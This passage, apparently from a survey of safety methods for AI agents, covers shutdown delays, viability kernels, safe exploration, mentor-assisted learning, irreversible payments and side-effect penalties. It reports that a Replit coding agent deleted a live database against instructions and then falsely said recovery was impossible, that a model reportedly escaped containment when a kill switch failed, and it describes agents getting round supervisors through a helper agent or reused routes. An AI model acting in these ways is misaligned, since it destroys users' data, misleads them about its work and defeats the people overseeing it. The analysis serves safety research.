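An agent can stop safely only in a shelter, the climate model's term for a region where the world stays acceptable without the agent. A shopping agent that has not yet paid is usually in a shelter, but an agent steering a moving car is not.

Stopping also takes time, and the agent may continue to act in the meantime. Suppose that in the six-state system a halted agent stays where it is in A, B or C, while D leads to F whether or not anyone acts. The table shows where a stop order is certain to work if the agent can make further moves before it takes effect:

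| Moves before the stop takes effect | States in which the order is certain to work |
|---|---|
| 0 | A, B, C |
| 1 | A, B |
| 2 | A |
| 3 | none |

These sets come from a variant of the deletion algorithm, with one pass for each extra move. A state is kept only if *every* move from it leads to a state that is also kept, because nobody controls what the agent does during the delay. With a delay of three moves, even an agent in A can reach D through B and C. If people rely on stopping the agent, its safe region can therefore be much smaller than the viability kernel, which here is {A, B} regardless of the delay.

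OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, explains the delay. A monitoring system sends Control Room the identity of a job that should stop. The next time the job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses. Because the software keeps recent permissions in temporary storage, a cancelled one can remain usable for up to 35 seconds. OpenAI is working to make the stop immediate.

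In 35 seconds, the simulated car would travel 350 metres, almost four times the length of its track. Control Room doesn't supervise cars, but a research agent that issued one command per second could issue 35 in that time. The 35 seconds start with the decision to intervene, so they exclude the time needed to notice the problem. Halting a model's output doesn't recall a message it has sent, and may not end a program it has already started.

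Whether 35 seconds is fast enough depends on what the agent can reach in that time. *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 statement from OpenAI, puts containment in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) at the research stage. A working sandbox removes the most dangerous moves, so a slow stop can still be safe, but 35 seconds may be too long if the agent gets out.

The stop can also fail. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch failed in an incident that September. In a model of the system, stopping should therefore be an action that can fail, like any other. OpenAI reduces this risk by automatically stopping model output if Control Room itself goes down. That default is sensible for a research job in a sandbox, but for an agent that is steering something, it would turn a fault in the safety system into an emergency.

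### Learning the boundary with less help

Pandya and colleagues needed a simulator for every task. A learned boundary also contains errors, so it helps if an agent keeps some distance from it. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani and colleagues keep the agent away from the boundary without computing it. They penalise failure and reward *entropy*, which is high when the agent spreads its choices evenly over many actions. Few actions are safe near the edge of the kernel, so an agent that avoids failure can't vary its choices much there and gets more reward by staying where it has many safe options.

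They tested this with a simulated pendulum that was rewarded for leaning towards 40 degrees, an angle its motor was too weak to hold. It failed if it tipped past 90 degrees. As they increased the weight on entropy, the pendulum settled closer to upright and withstood stronger random disturbances.

A higher weight on entropy added safety but made a hopping robot move more slowly. In some runs the robot learned to stand still, which Massiani and colleagues call arguably the most robust behaviour. A high enough weight can also outweigh any fixed penalty for failure, so the penalty has to grow with the weight. Even then, an agent that chooses at random in this way has a small chance of taking a fatal action. But Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty makes the agent's most likely action safe, so a user can deploy a version that always takes that action.

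Wang and Zhang (2026) learn the kernel from recorded data, without a simulator or equations, in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their method imitates Saint-Pierre's deletion algorithm. A recorded step counts as safe if it breaks no limit and ends in a state that survived the previous pass. They train a neural network on these yes-or-no labels to predict which states survive the current pass, and they repeat this until the region of surviving states stops shrinking.

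The yes-or-no labels avoid a problem with Pandya and colleagues' training method, which discounts the future by 1 percent per step to make learning stable. If the margin is 1 now and will certainly fall to −1 in about 70 steps, the discounted value is above zero, so the filter would treat the state as safe. This doesn't matter on a track that takes about 18 steps or in a shop with five removals, but it could matter for an agent that works for hours and takes thousands of steps.

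Wang and Zhang tested their method on a simulated car that has to avoid a round obstacle. They trained it on 200,000 recorded steps and compared its results with a separately computed kernel. After about 46 seconds of training, it wrongly labelled 0.42 percent of the lost states as safe and 0.62 percent of the safe states as lost. FISOR, an earlier method, labelled 5.5 percent of the safe states as lost, which made it less accurate overall, but it labelled practically no lost states as safe. FISOR may therefore be the better choice for a region that an agent must never enter.

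Wang and Zhang's method kept average violations within the permitted limit on all 17 simulated robot and driving tasks, typically at 3 or 4 percent of that limit. This is a good result for a rule that tolerates some violations, but the method did not eliminate them.

The proof that the method finds a safe region assumes a system without randomness and records in which safe actions are reasonably common. If the records don't include the one action that could have saved a state, the method may delete that state, much as a patient could look beyond help because nobody had tried the right treatment. A wrong deletion is permanent and can cause further wrong deletions in later passes.

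Each of these methods also needs a definition of failure before training begins. Pandya and colleagues note that their guardrails work only for the definition of failure they were trained with, and that reliable simulators don't yet exist for many of the tasks people give to agents. Training the shopping guardrail took 150 hours on one graphics card. If the shopping agent later gained access to the user's bank account, the guardrail would still protect only the $50 budget until somebody defined a new margin, built a simulator of the account and retrained the guardrail.

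## A learner that does not know which mistakes are fatal

The driving guardrail learned from simulated crashes, and the sepsis method learned from recorded deaths. An agent that meets a new kind of danger in the real world has no such examples, so it has to learn while it acts, when one wrong action may cause irreversible harm.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls the simplest such case the *Heaven or Hell* problem. A learner has two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever (Heaven) and the other to low reward forever (Hell), and the learner can't tell which is which. If it picks the left action with probability p, it fails with probability p when left is Hell and 1 − p when right is Hell. At least one of these probabilities is one half or more, so no learner can guarantee a failure probability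 below one half. More time doesn't help, because the learner can't undo its first choice.

Most learning theory sets up its problems so that fatal mistakes either cannot happen or do not count against the learner. Often the learner returns to the start after each attempt, so it can try both actions and remember what happened. Other work assumes *ergodicity*, which means roughly that every state can be reached from every other, so no mistake is permanent. Theorists also commonly compare the learner only with the best anyone could do from its present position. A learner in Hell meets that standard whatever it does, because every action there is equally bad.

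*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tests an ordinary learner without resets. A simulated object had to reach a goal without being permanently trapped by a growing hazard. The learner always succeeded with the hazard off. It was trapped 63 percent of the time with the hazard at a quarter of full strength, and 85 percent at half strength. A shield that models which moves are reversible cut these figures to 0 and 21 percent, but at quarter strength the object reached the goal only half the time. Favouring exploration that looked useful for the task helped much less, because the most rewarding paths often ran through the hazard.

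### Small risks over many steps

A real agent usually faces many slightly dangerous choices rather than one choice between Heaven and Hell. With a 0.1 percent risk per step, as with the one-in-a-thousand slip in the six-state system, the agent has only about a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 steps. To have a 99 percent chance, it must keep the risk per step near 1 in 100,000 for 1,000 steps, or near 1 in 100 million for a million steps.

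Steady improvement may not be enough to avoid catastrophe either. Suppose the risk of catastrophe at step t is 1/t, starting at step 2. The average risk through step 1,000 is about 0.65 percent, and it keeps falling towards zero. But the chance of surviving past step T is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × ... × (T−1)/T, which equals 1/T, or 0.1 percent at step 1,000. If the risk falls as 1/t² instead, the chance of survival never drops below one half. The usual goal in learning theory is an average loss that shrinks to zero, but avoiding catastrophe requires the total risk across all steps to stay small.

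### An agent that tries everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, asked what happens to an agent that explores enough to succeed anywhere. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, it eventually does as well as possible from wherever it then is. This is a modest demand, since even an agent in a trap can meet it. The proof also assumes that the real environment contains no Heaven, meaning that no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever. It then goes like this:

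1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action a few times and then gives it up, although the opportunity keeps returning.
2. Imagine a second world that matches the real one until the agent tries that course once more, and then pays the maximum reward forever. Everything the agent has seen fits both worlds.
3. The agent's guarantee covers the second world too. There it passes up a perfect future at every new opportunity, which contradicts the guarantee. It must therefore keep trying every course of action, however often it has failed.
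4. If one of those courses has a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent each time, 500 tries leave it less than a 1 percent chance of survival. Further tries push that chance to zero.
5. The agent survives only if such opportunities stop arising.

Cohen and colleagues call an agent *incapacitated* if it can no longer bring about its own destruction. A person with no means of self-destruction would have very little freedom. Cohen and colleagues note that mental hospitals worry even about pens. The theorem applies to any event, not only the agent's own destruction, so a catastrophe for other people must also either happen or move permanently out of the agent's reach.

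The theorem doesn't specify when this will happen, and it concerns a guarantee that practical agents don't have. It rules out the goal of eventually finding the best behaviour whatever the world is like. As a child, one of the researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested the idea, so he never found out whether it would work.

An agent can reasonably decide to stop exploring. In an example from the same paper, a safe action always earns 0.5. Another action earns 0 until an unknown date and 1 from then on, with a 50 percent chance that the date never comes. The agent multiplies rewards by 0.9 for each step of delay. Testing the second action once at the start is worthwhile because it raises the expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. After a failed test at step 100, another test would lower the expected value to at most 0.46, so the agent keeps taking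 the safe action. That choice may be wrong forever, but the agent has weighed that possibility. To do so, it needed probabilities for the possible worlds before it began, which Heaven or Hell doesn't supply.

### Exploring only with a way back

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) also starts from such probabilities. Its agent may explore only with policies that give it at least a chosen probability, δ, of being able to return home if someone recalls it at a random time. This resembles a rule to stay in the capture basin of the home state, except that the agent is unsure where its actions lead.

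An agent can be certain that a return route exists without knowing where it is. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples, the route lies one way in half of the possible worlds and the other way in the other half. They therefore require a single return policy that works with probability δ across all the worlds the agent considers possible. Deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Their algorithm instead uses a stricter condition that is quicker to check and still guarantees the required probability.

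They tested it on a simulated rover exploring two square kilometres of Mars, using real terrain data. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater it couldn't leave. They measured how much uncertainty about the terrain the rover removed in 15,000 steps:

| Required chance of return | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
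| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

The unrestricted rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. The cautious rover learned more than that, but much less than a rover allowed to take moderate risks. No policy could satisfy a requirement of 100 percent. The 98 percent figure applies to one plan at a time. After each step the algorithm plans again and treats the rover's current position as home, so 98 percent safety is not guaranteed for the whole journey.

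In another of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples, two policies make the same first move and pass through the same state. One is safe at a level of 0.8, while the other is certain to end in a state with no exit. Moldovan and Abbeel conclude that the shared state is neither safe nor unsafe, because the danger depends on how often the agent visits a state and what it does there. They would therefore define safety for policies rather than states. A forbidden region could still be defined if the description of the state included the risk already taken and the time remaining. But the region would then depend on the agent's record as well as the world, and two agents in identical situations could face different boundaries.

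### When the evidence comes too late

*When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) shows that a cautious agent can fail to learn which action is fatal through small, safe tests, even with unlimited time, because a test may use up the safety margin it is meant to protect.

His example is a machine that is either healthy or worn. Running it at speed u for one round earns u. This uses up thermal headroom in proportion to u² if the machine is worn, and none if it is healthy. After each round, a noisy sensor gives weak evidence of whether the machine is worn. Suppose the top speed is 1, a worn machine has 10 units of headroom and loses u² per round, and the sensor noise has a standard deviation of 1. Over 1,000 rounds, a healthy machine at full speed earns 1,000. A controller that must also protect a worn machine can run at a speed of only 0.1, which earns 100.

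The controller has to be nearly sure that the machine is healthy before it speeds up. Saligrama defines a *commitment* as the first action that would leave a worn machine with no safe continuation. The controller has to justify a commitment with earlier sensor readings, because the next reading comes too late. Within the headroom of a worn machine, the readings can typically shift the odds by a factor of about 150, however the controller spreads its tests over time. To keep the probability of ruining a worn machine to at most one in a million, the controller needs to shift the odds by a factor of roughly a million. Saligrama's inequality implies that it can then speed up on at most about 41 percent of healthy machines.

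A longer run makes this worse. Saligrama lowers the permitted risk as the number of rounds grows, but the available evidence stays the same, so for a million rounds the share falls to about 20 percent. The difficulty disappears when the agent can repeat a safe and informative test. In his braking example, hard braking is such a test, so a controller can learn how well the brakes work and then perform almost as well as one that knew from the start.

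### Asking a mentor

A *mentor* lets an agent learn about an action without trying it. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent, Mentee, that leaves all exploration to a mentor. Mentee hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control goes to zero. Mentee is idealised because it assigns a probability to every computable environment.

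Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do without those probabilities. At each step t, their agent observes a situation x and either chooses an action or asks the mentor, who demonstrates what the mentor would do there. The payoff μ_t(x, y) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step if the agent takes action y, given that none has happened before. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its payoffs, and its *regret* is the gap between the mentor's chance and its own:

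regret = ∏ μ_t(x_t, mentor's action) − ∏ μ_t(x_t, agent's action)

The product of the payoffs matters because no later success can make up for a zero. An agent with a payoff of 1 on 999 steps and 0 on one step has an average of 0.999 but a product of 0. The agent never observes these payoffs, because in practice people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

Plaut and colleagues want the regret to approach zero as the number of steps, T, grows. They also want the share of steps on which the agent asks to approach zero, since an agent that always asks would achieve the first aim trivially. For this the mentor's advice must carry over to similar situations, an assumption they call *local generalization*. Writing m(x) for the mentor's action in situation x:

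|μ_t(x, m(x)) − μ_t(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

The left side is the change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe when an agent in x copies what the mentor did in x′. The right side is the distance between x and x′ multiplied by a constant, L. Advice from a nearby situation may therefore be slightly wrong, but not disastrously wrong.

### Why a mentor is not always enough

Plaut and colleagues proved that, even with this assumption, avoiding catastrophe is impossible in general. If an agent asks its mentor for help on a vanishing share of steps, then in some environments its chance of catastrophe approaches 100 percent, even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

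The proof divides a line of possible situations into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent find it in the next. Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, and L is 1. The agent asks no questions in at least 9,000 sections, so it can only guess there. The worst mistake carries a risk of 1 in 20,000, and the average mistake 1 in 40,000. But the agent makes about 450,000 mistakes, so its chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

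This works only with the right number of sections. With a million sections instead, each mistake would be so minor that the agent would survive more than half the time even if it were always wrong. The proof uses more sections than questions but fewer than steps, so that the agent can't ask about most sections but its mistakes still add up.

### When a few questions are enough

The positive theorem applies only if the mentor's behaviour is not too complicated. The *VC dimension* of a set of policies is the largest number of situations for which the policies in the set produce every possible combination of two actions. Policies with one switching point, such as "brake if the obstacle is closer than some distance", form a set with VC dimension 1. Plaut and colleagues proved that an agent can succeed if this dimension is finite and the situations don't cluster too tightly. It can also succeed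 when the situations arrive in the worst possible order if a stricter measure, the *Littlestone dimension*, is finite.

This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the mentors in that proof are too complicated to satisfy the condition. With 10,000 independent sections, the VC dimension is 10,000, and it grows without limit as the proof adds sections. If the mentor's policy instead switched only once, each answer would reveal the policy in many sections, and the learner could find the section where the switch occurs with about 14 well-chosen questions.

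The algorithm lets candidate policies propose an action, giving more weight to those that have agreed with the mentor so that mistakes are rare. To keep any mistake minor, it then finds the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor took that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor; otherwise it acts. It also asks at random occasionally, to correct the weights.

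The agent never learns where the irrecoverable set begins. In effect, the algorithm forbids unfamiliar actions, and the permitted region grows with every answer from the mentor. This is attractive for an open-ended agent because nobody has to list the catastrophes beforehand, but the agent must know a set of policies that includes the mentor's.

### Rewards, and choices that change the future

Plaut, Zhu and Russell compare the agent and the mentor in the same situations, so their measure of regret can miss a fatal mistake. Suppose that in the six-state system catastrophe means arriving in F, and the agent moves from C to D where the mentor would have moved to E. The catastrophe hasn't happened yet, so that step gets a payoff of 1. In D the mentor would fail as well, so both products are zero and the agent's regret is zero. The model gives a useful answer only if someone counts entering D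 as the catastrophe, which requires knowing the point of no return.

In the 2025 paper that introduced Heaven or Hell, Plaut and colleagues remove this problem by starting the agent and the mentor in the same state, letting each follow its own path, and comparing the rewards they collect. Under this comparison, an agent that enters Hell while the mentor enters Heaven loses almost all the reward. The proof measures a step's risk by the probability that the agent's action leads somewhere the mentor's would not. Each such departure can lose at most the reward for the whole run, so if the total probability of departures approaches zero, the average loss per step does too.

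Both the lost reward and the number of questions grow at most in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), apart from constants and a logarithm, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. For a million steps, that part of the formula gives:

| Dimensions (n) | Exponent | Questions, or reward lost, out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 21/22 | 534,000 |
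| 100 | 201/202 | 934,000 |

With ten dimensions, the agent may therefore need help on more than half of its steps. The bound on lost reward also contains the logarithm of T, which is about 14 for a million steps. This raises the bound to 7.4 million, although no agent can lose more than 1 million. Even with every other constant set to 1, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss until about 10^44 steps.

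This is a worst-case upper limit, and a real agent might do far better. The limit is weak because an agent needs a great many examples to cover a space with many dimensions, not because some mistakes are catastrophic. Plaut and colleagues point out that earlier work on recoverable errors has exactly the same exponent, and they suggest that records collected beforehand could considerably reduce the number of questions. The theorem proves that safe learning is possible in principle, but it gives no practical assurance about an agent whose situation takes hundreds of numbers to describe.

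### Abstaining when nobody can help

A mentor may be unavailable or too expensive. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) replaces the mentor with a safe default. At each step the agent can abstain, which always earns zero, or carry out a policy it learned earlier, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works in familiar situations, and the reward changes only gradually as situations become less familiar.

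They prove that an agent that always acts on the first step can have an infinite expected loss if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. They also prove that caution has limits. If every situation is very unfamiliar, no safe test exists, and the agent faces the Heaven or Hell problem again. It can either abstain forever and possibly miss a large benefit, or act once and risk disaster.

The algorithm abstains outside a trusted region around familiar situations. It divides that region into small boxes and acts in each box until the results show that acting there does harm, then permanently abstains in that box. The agent does make harmful mistakes this way, but the size of the trusted region limits how harmful they can be.

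The average loss approaches zero for any fixed distribution of situations, but the guarantee again needs a very long run. With one dimension and the constants set to 1, the bound's main term for a million steps is about 1.9 million, while an agent that always abstained would lose at most 1 million. The bound becomes better than permanent inaction only after about 24 million steps. Liaw and Plaut also acknowledge that no error in their model is absolutely irreparable, because a long enough run can make up for any of them. Their model therefore does not cover inescapable traps.

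Language-model agents can abstain too, but they may need firm instructions. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks with vague instructions, such as transferring money or opening a smart lock. A language model scored the agents' safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Telling the agents they could quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. Telling them they must quit when they lacked information or could not rule out harm raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Bonagiri and colleagues attribute the difference to a "compulsion to act".

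The models behind these averages differed widely. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72 percent of the tasks under the strict instruction, and its safety score rose from 1.0 to 2.2. GPT-5 quit 12 percent, and its score rose from 1.8 to 2.1, while the smallest Llama model never quit and became slightly less safe. Helpfulness had little room to fall, since most models scored around 1 out of 3 or lower without the option to quit. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents, but the experiment shows how much the wording of an instruction can matter. Whether quitting is safe depends on the task, as the example of the moving car showed.

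### A good mentor, a good measure and enough time

The mentor theorems guarantee only that the agent will be nearly as safe as its mentor. If the mentor runs a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe at every step, the agent may do the same, and neither is likely to get through 1,000 steps safely. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that people should perhaps avoid an application if no mentor can handle it at near-zero risk. For an open-ended agent, the hard cases are the ones that are also new to the mentor. The mentor can then only guess, and the agent will repeat that guess in similar situations.

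What the agent asks the mentor also matters. Cohen and colleagues believe that a mentor may avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions because they are complex and unfamiliar, even if the mentor can't recognise the danger. The agent can benefit from this habit by asking what the mentor would do. If it instead asks the mentor to approve a proposed action, the mentor has to spot the danger, which is harder. The number of questions makes either task harder. At ten seconds per answer, 534,000 questions would take about 1,480 hours, or 37 working weeks, and a tired mentor may no longer be safe.

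The measure of similarity is a more basic difficulty. Suppose two situations are 0.001 apart, and the mentor's action in one would be fatal in the other. L must then be at least 1,000, which makes the limit on regret 1,000 times weaker. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues discuss spots on an X-ray that measure 3 and 3.1 millimetres. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 millimetres, they reply, a good description would have to place these two spots far apart. That is sound, but the designer of the description would then have to know where the jump is, which the agent was supposed to learn. The agent doesn't need to know L or the full description, only how far its current situation is from earlier ones. The theorem assumes that it computes this distance perfectly, and the researchers acknowledge that detecting unfamiliar situations reliably remains an open problem.

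The models also let the agent ask and receive an answer before anything else happens. In practice, the agent has to ask early enough to get the answer before the point of no return. In the six-state system, an agent that asks in C can still learn to go to E, but once it is in D, even the best mentor can't help. Pandya and colleagues' simulated car travels 50 metres, more than half the length of its track, while a supervisor takes five seconds to reply. The agent would have to ask while the road ahead still looked clear, but an algorithm that asks only in unfamiliar situations would not ask then.

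## Payments and deletions that cannot be undone

In July 2025, an AI coding agent from Replit deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin was building for SaaStr, his business community for software founders. Replit's customers build software by describing what they want. Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025). SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles.

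The agent told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function could not restore the database and that every version of it was gone. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked. Fortune (2025) also reports that the data was recovered, but describes the recovery as manual. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* nevertheless reported that no rollback was possible. The Stack reports that Replit's quick-start guide already stated that a rollback also reverses database changes.

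The deletion was therefore a repairable failure, like E in the six-state system, but the agent described it as irreparable, like F. If Lemkin had believed the agent and stopped looking for a backup, the loss might have become permanent.

The main alternative to a forbidden region is to restrict irreversible *acts*. That requires someone to know which acts are irreversible, and this agent was wrong about an act it had just carried out. The rule may therefore be less simple than it seems, even though nobody has to map the states from which recovery is impossible.

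### Banning acts instead of states

A move is irreversible if no sequence of moves leads back to the state before it. In the original six-state system, only the moves from C to D and from D to F are irreversible. A ban on irreversible moves therefore sends an agent in C to E, from which it can recover. That is the right choice, and applying the ban doesn't require anyone to decide which states are acceptable.

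The rule works badly if A has no move to B, because it then forbids entering A, the one state where the agent could stay safe forever. An agent in B has to keep cycling through C and E instead.

Ordinary work involves many moves like the one into A. Paying a bill or sending an email is usually irreversible. An agent that could do neither would be safe but not very useful, so a practical rule has to restrict how an agent makes irreversible moves instead of banning them all.

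### A preview before every payment

*Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (Yin, 2026) proposes such rules for agents that move money on public ledgers like Ethereum, where nobody can reverse a completed payment. A state in this system records every balance by wallet, ledger, address and type of holding. Before the agent signs anything, it must show the user exactly which balances will change and by how much.

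The rules are meant to guarantee *execution fidelity*:

real(σ) ∈ {∅, {τ}}

Here σ is one session, τ is the payment in the preview, and real(σ) is the collection of payments that actually go through. Either nothing happens, or the previewed payment happens exactly once. Yin derives seven rules from this condition:

| Rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Sign only after confirmation of the exact preview | A payment nobody has approved |
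| Check the balance on the ledger itself just before signing | A payment the account can no longer cover |
| Report an unclear outcome as uncertain, never as failed | A needless second attempt |
| Report success only after finding the payment on the ledger | A false report of success |
| Limit each caller to the actions it has permission for | A payment by the wrong caller |
| Retry only after the ledger shows that the first attempt had no effect | Paying twice |
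| Answer a repeated message with the earlier reply | Acting twice on one request |

The rule about retries came from a real loss. On 30 April 2026, an automated agent tried to exchange 200 USDT, a digital token tied to the dollar, for bitcoin. The payment software reported a failure, so the agent tried again. Both exchanges had gone through, and it had spent 400 USDT. The second exchange was the same act as the first and was wrong only because the first had succeeded. An agent following a rule about acts therefore still needs accurate information about the state.

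A preview splits an irreversible payment into two steps, preparing it and confirming it. The agent can abandon the payment after the first step without consequence, so only the confirmation is irreversible. This works only if the software enforces the confirmation step. In Yin's system, some programs sent the word "false" as text, and the payment software read any text as "true", so it treated unconfirmed payments as confirmed.

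The guarantee doesn't cover whether the preview matches what the user wanted. A person can check that quickly, but when an agent runs unattended, the software checks only whether the agent may make that kind of payment. If the user asks the agent to send one unit and it transfers ten, the transfer still satisfies every rule.

Yin tested the rules on 60 prompts designed to provoke mistakes:

| Model | Passed without the rules | Passed with the rules |
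|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10.2% | 81.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7-highspeed | 10.0% | 86.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 56.7% | 60.0% |

The average gain was about 74 percentage points for the first two models and about 3 for Gemini, which declined to use the payment tools on 46 of the 60 prompts even without the rules. Yin concludes that a test with only one model can make a safety system look almost arbitrarily good or bad, depending on which model the tester chooses.

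The large gains are also less impressive than they look. On prompts where the agent should not complete a payment, the scoring counts a preview as a pass, and the rules force the agent to produce a preview first. In the runs without the rules, Yin recorded only the first action each model attempted and never let it see a result and reconsider. Turning off the balance check, or the check that a payment appears on the ledger, changed the pass rates by less than four points, so the test provides little evidence of what those two rules contribute.

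The rules probably make the agent less productive too. None of the automated buyer's 87 scheduled runs produced a duplicate payment, but only 28 succeeded. Another 28 ended with a referral to a human, 21 ended in errors and 10 stopped for safety.

### When monitoring can't lower the risk

Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that when agents make irreversible commitments, a company can't replace prior approval with watching for trouble as they act. Both work at the US Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity.

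They assume that a commitment takes no time, and that the rate of catastrophic commitments depends only on which actions the agent has available. Monitoring and intervention don't affect the rate. If these commitments occur at random at a constant rate Λ, the probability of at least one within time T is:

P = 1 − e^(−ΛT)

If the rate is 0.001 per day, or an average of one event every 1,000 days, the probability of at least one event within a year is about 31 percent. Adding monitors or checking more often doesn't change this probability, because the formula includes neither. Removing enough dangerous actions to halve the rate lowers it to about 17 percent, and removing all of them lowers it to zero.

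The conclusion nearly restates the assumption. Nagaraj and Lee also ran a simulation in which changing the monitoring did not change the probability. But the simulation drew the time of the catastrophe independently of the monitors, as they acknowledge, so no other result was possible.

The assumption is realistic for a commitment that comes without warning, but less so if the agent behaves suspiciously first. If a monitor notices this on day 100 and someone withdraws the agent's payment rights, the probability for the year falls from 31 to about 10 percent. Nagaraj and Lee list withdrawing permissions as a possible intervention during a run. This changes which actions the agent has available, so by their own assumption it should change the rate.

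Many commitments also take time or can be delayed. Nagaraj and Lee accept that the result fails if a commitment can still be stopped for some time after it starts. For instance, a bank can hold a transfer for an hour while a safety filter checks it. Nagaraj and Lee classify such delays as prevention because someone has to build them in beforehand. But a delay achieves little unless a person or program checks the payment before the delay ends, so their disagreement with supporters of monitoring is partly about labels.

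The delay also has to be long enough for the monitor to detect a violation. In one of the paper's examples, a monitor that checks a trading agent every tenth of a second takes about 3.5 seconds on average to do so. By the same formula, a monitor that checks every 30 seconds takes about 17.5 minutes. Holding each trade for five minutes would usually be enough with the faster monitor but not with the slower one.

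The advice to change the available actions is sound when an act is truly instantaneous. Trading firms can't take back an executed trade, so they set hard limits on order size at the point where orders leave the firm. After the deletion, Replit similarly began separating development databases from production databases automatically, according to Fortune. A proper separation makes the agent unable to delete live data, which Lemkin's instructions had not done.

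Removing actions is less effective when an agent can reach the same result in other ways. Han and Boyle (2026), in *From Emergence to Reversibility*, imagine a group of delivery agents that needs a fresh route for every trip, so a supervisor can close a region by withholding routes to it. The agents later learn to save and reuse old routes. The supervisor can still withhold new routes, but deliveries into the closed region continue without any agent exceeding its permissions.

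Han and Boyle therefore want every stage of the system's growth to leave at least one intervention that can keep the risk of a specified effect below a set limit while the system still provides a required level of service. They compare this condition to viability theory. Because it applies to the system's present state and history, a restriction that began with acts again defines a region in which the system has to stay.

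### Charging for lost options

Another approach is to let an agent take irreversible actions but subtract a penalty from its ordinary reward when it does. Researchers developed two well-known penalties of this kind in the late 2010s.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability* in 2018. It penalises an agent for making states harder to reach than they would be from a baseline state:

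penalty = (1/N) × Σ max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

The sum runs over all N states s. R(x, s) measures how easily the agent can get from x to s. In the simplest version, it is 1 if a route exists and 0 otherwise.

In the original six-state system, the agent can reach every state from A. With A as the baseline, B, C and E carry no penalty, because the agent can reach every state from them too. From D it can reach only D and F, so the penalty is 4/6 for the four states it can no longer reach. The penalty in F is 5/6. The formula therefore identifies the irrecoverable set without requiring K as an input.

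It fails in the version where A has no exit. With B as the baseline, entering A makes five states unreachable, so the penalty is 5/6, the same as for F and more than for D. Permanent safety and permanent ruin receive the same penalty because the formula counts lost states whether or not anyone would want to reach them.

*Attainable utility preservation*, which Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses goals instead of states. As Han and Boyle put it, the method protects a single agent's future options, measured by auxiliary rewards. The penalty for action a in state s is:

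penalty = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|

Q_i(s, a) is how well the agent could pursue auxiliary goal i after taking action a, and Q_i(s, nothing) is how well it could after doing nothing. Suppose that after doing nothing, it could score 5 on one goal and 3 on another. An action that changes these scores to 5 and 0 has a penalty of 3, and so does one that changes them to 8 and 3. The penalty applies to gains as well as losses to discourage the agent from acquiring money or access it doesn't need.

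Both methods depend heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, the methods penalise the agent for changes that would have happened anyway, which gives it a reason to prevent them. If the baseline is the world as it would have been without the agent, the agent may undo its own good work. In a standard example, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before the vase falls and breaks. The agent then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken without it. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes this incentive, but can miss delayed harm unless the calculation includes future effects.

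Stuart Armstrong pointed out another loophole, in which an agent builds a second agent to do the work and avoids a large penalty by keeping its own abilities close to the baseline.

Later work made the penalties more practical. Calculating the reachability of every state is impossible in a large system, but in 2020 Turner and colleagues found that one randomly generated auxiliary goal was enough to reduce side effects in SafeLife, a simulated world based on Conway's Game of Life. In the same year, Krakovna and colleagues tried rewarding agents for keeping possible future tasks achievable. These results are useful for simulated worlds where most damage is unwanted, but a random goal doesn't distinguish welcome permanent changes from terrible ones. Choosing goals that do would require the same judgement about what is acceptable that K was meant to express.

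A penalty also does not guarantee that the agent will never move from C to D, because a large enough reward for the move will outweigh it.

### Small risks in a long series

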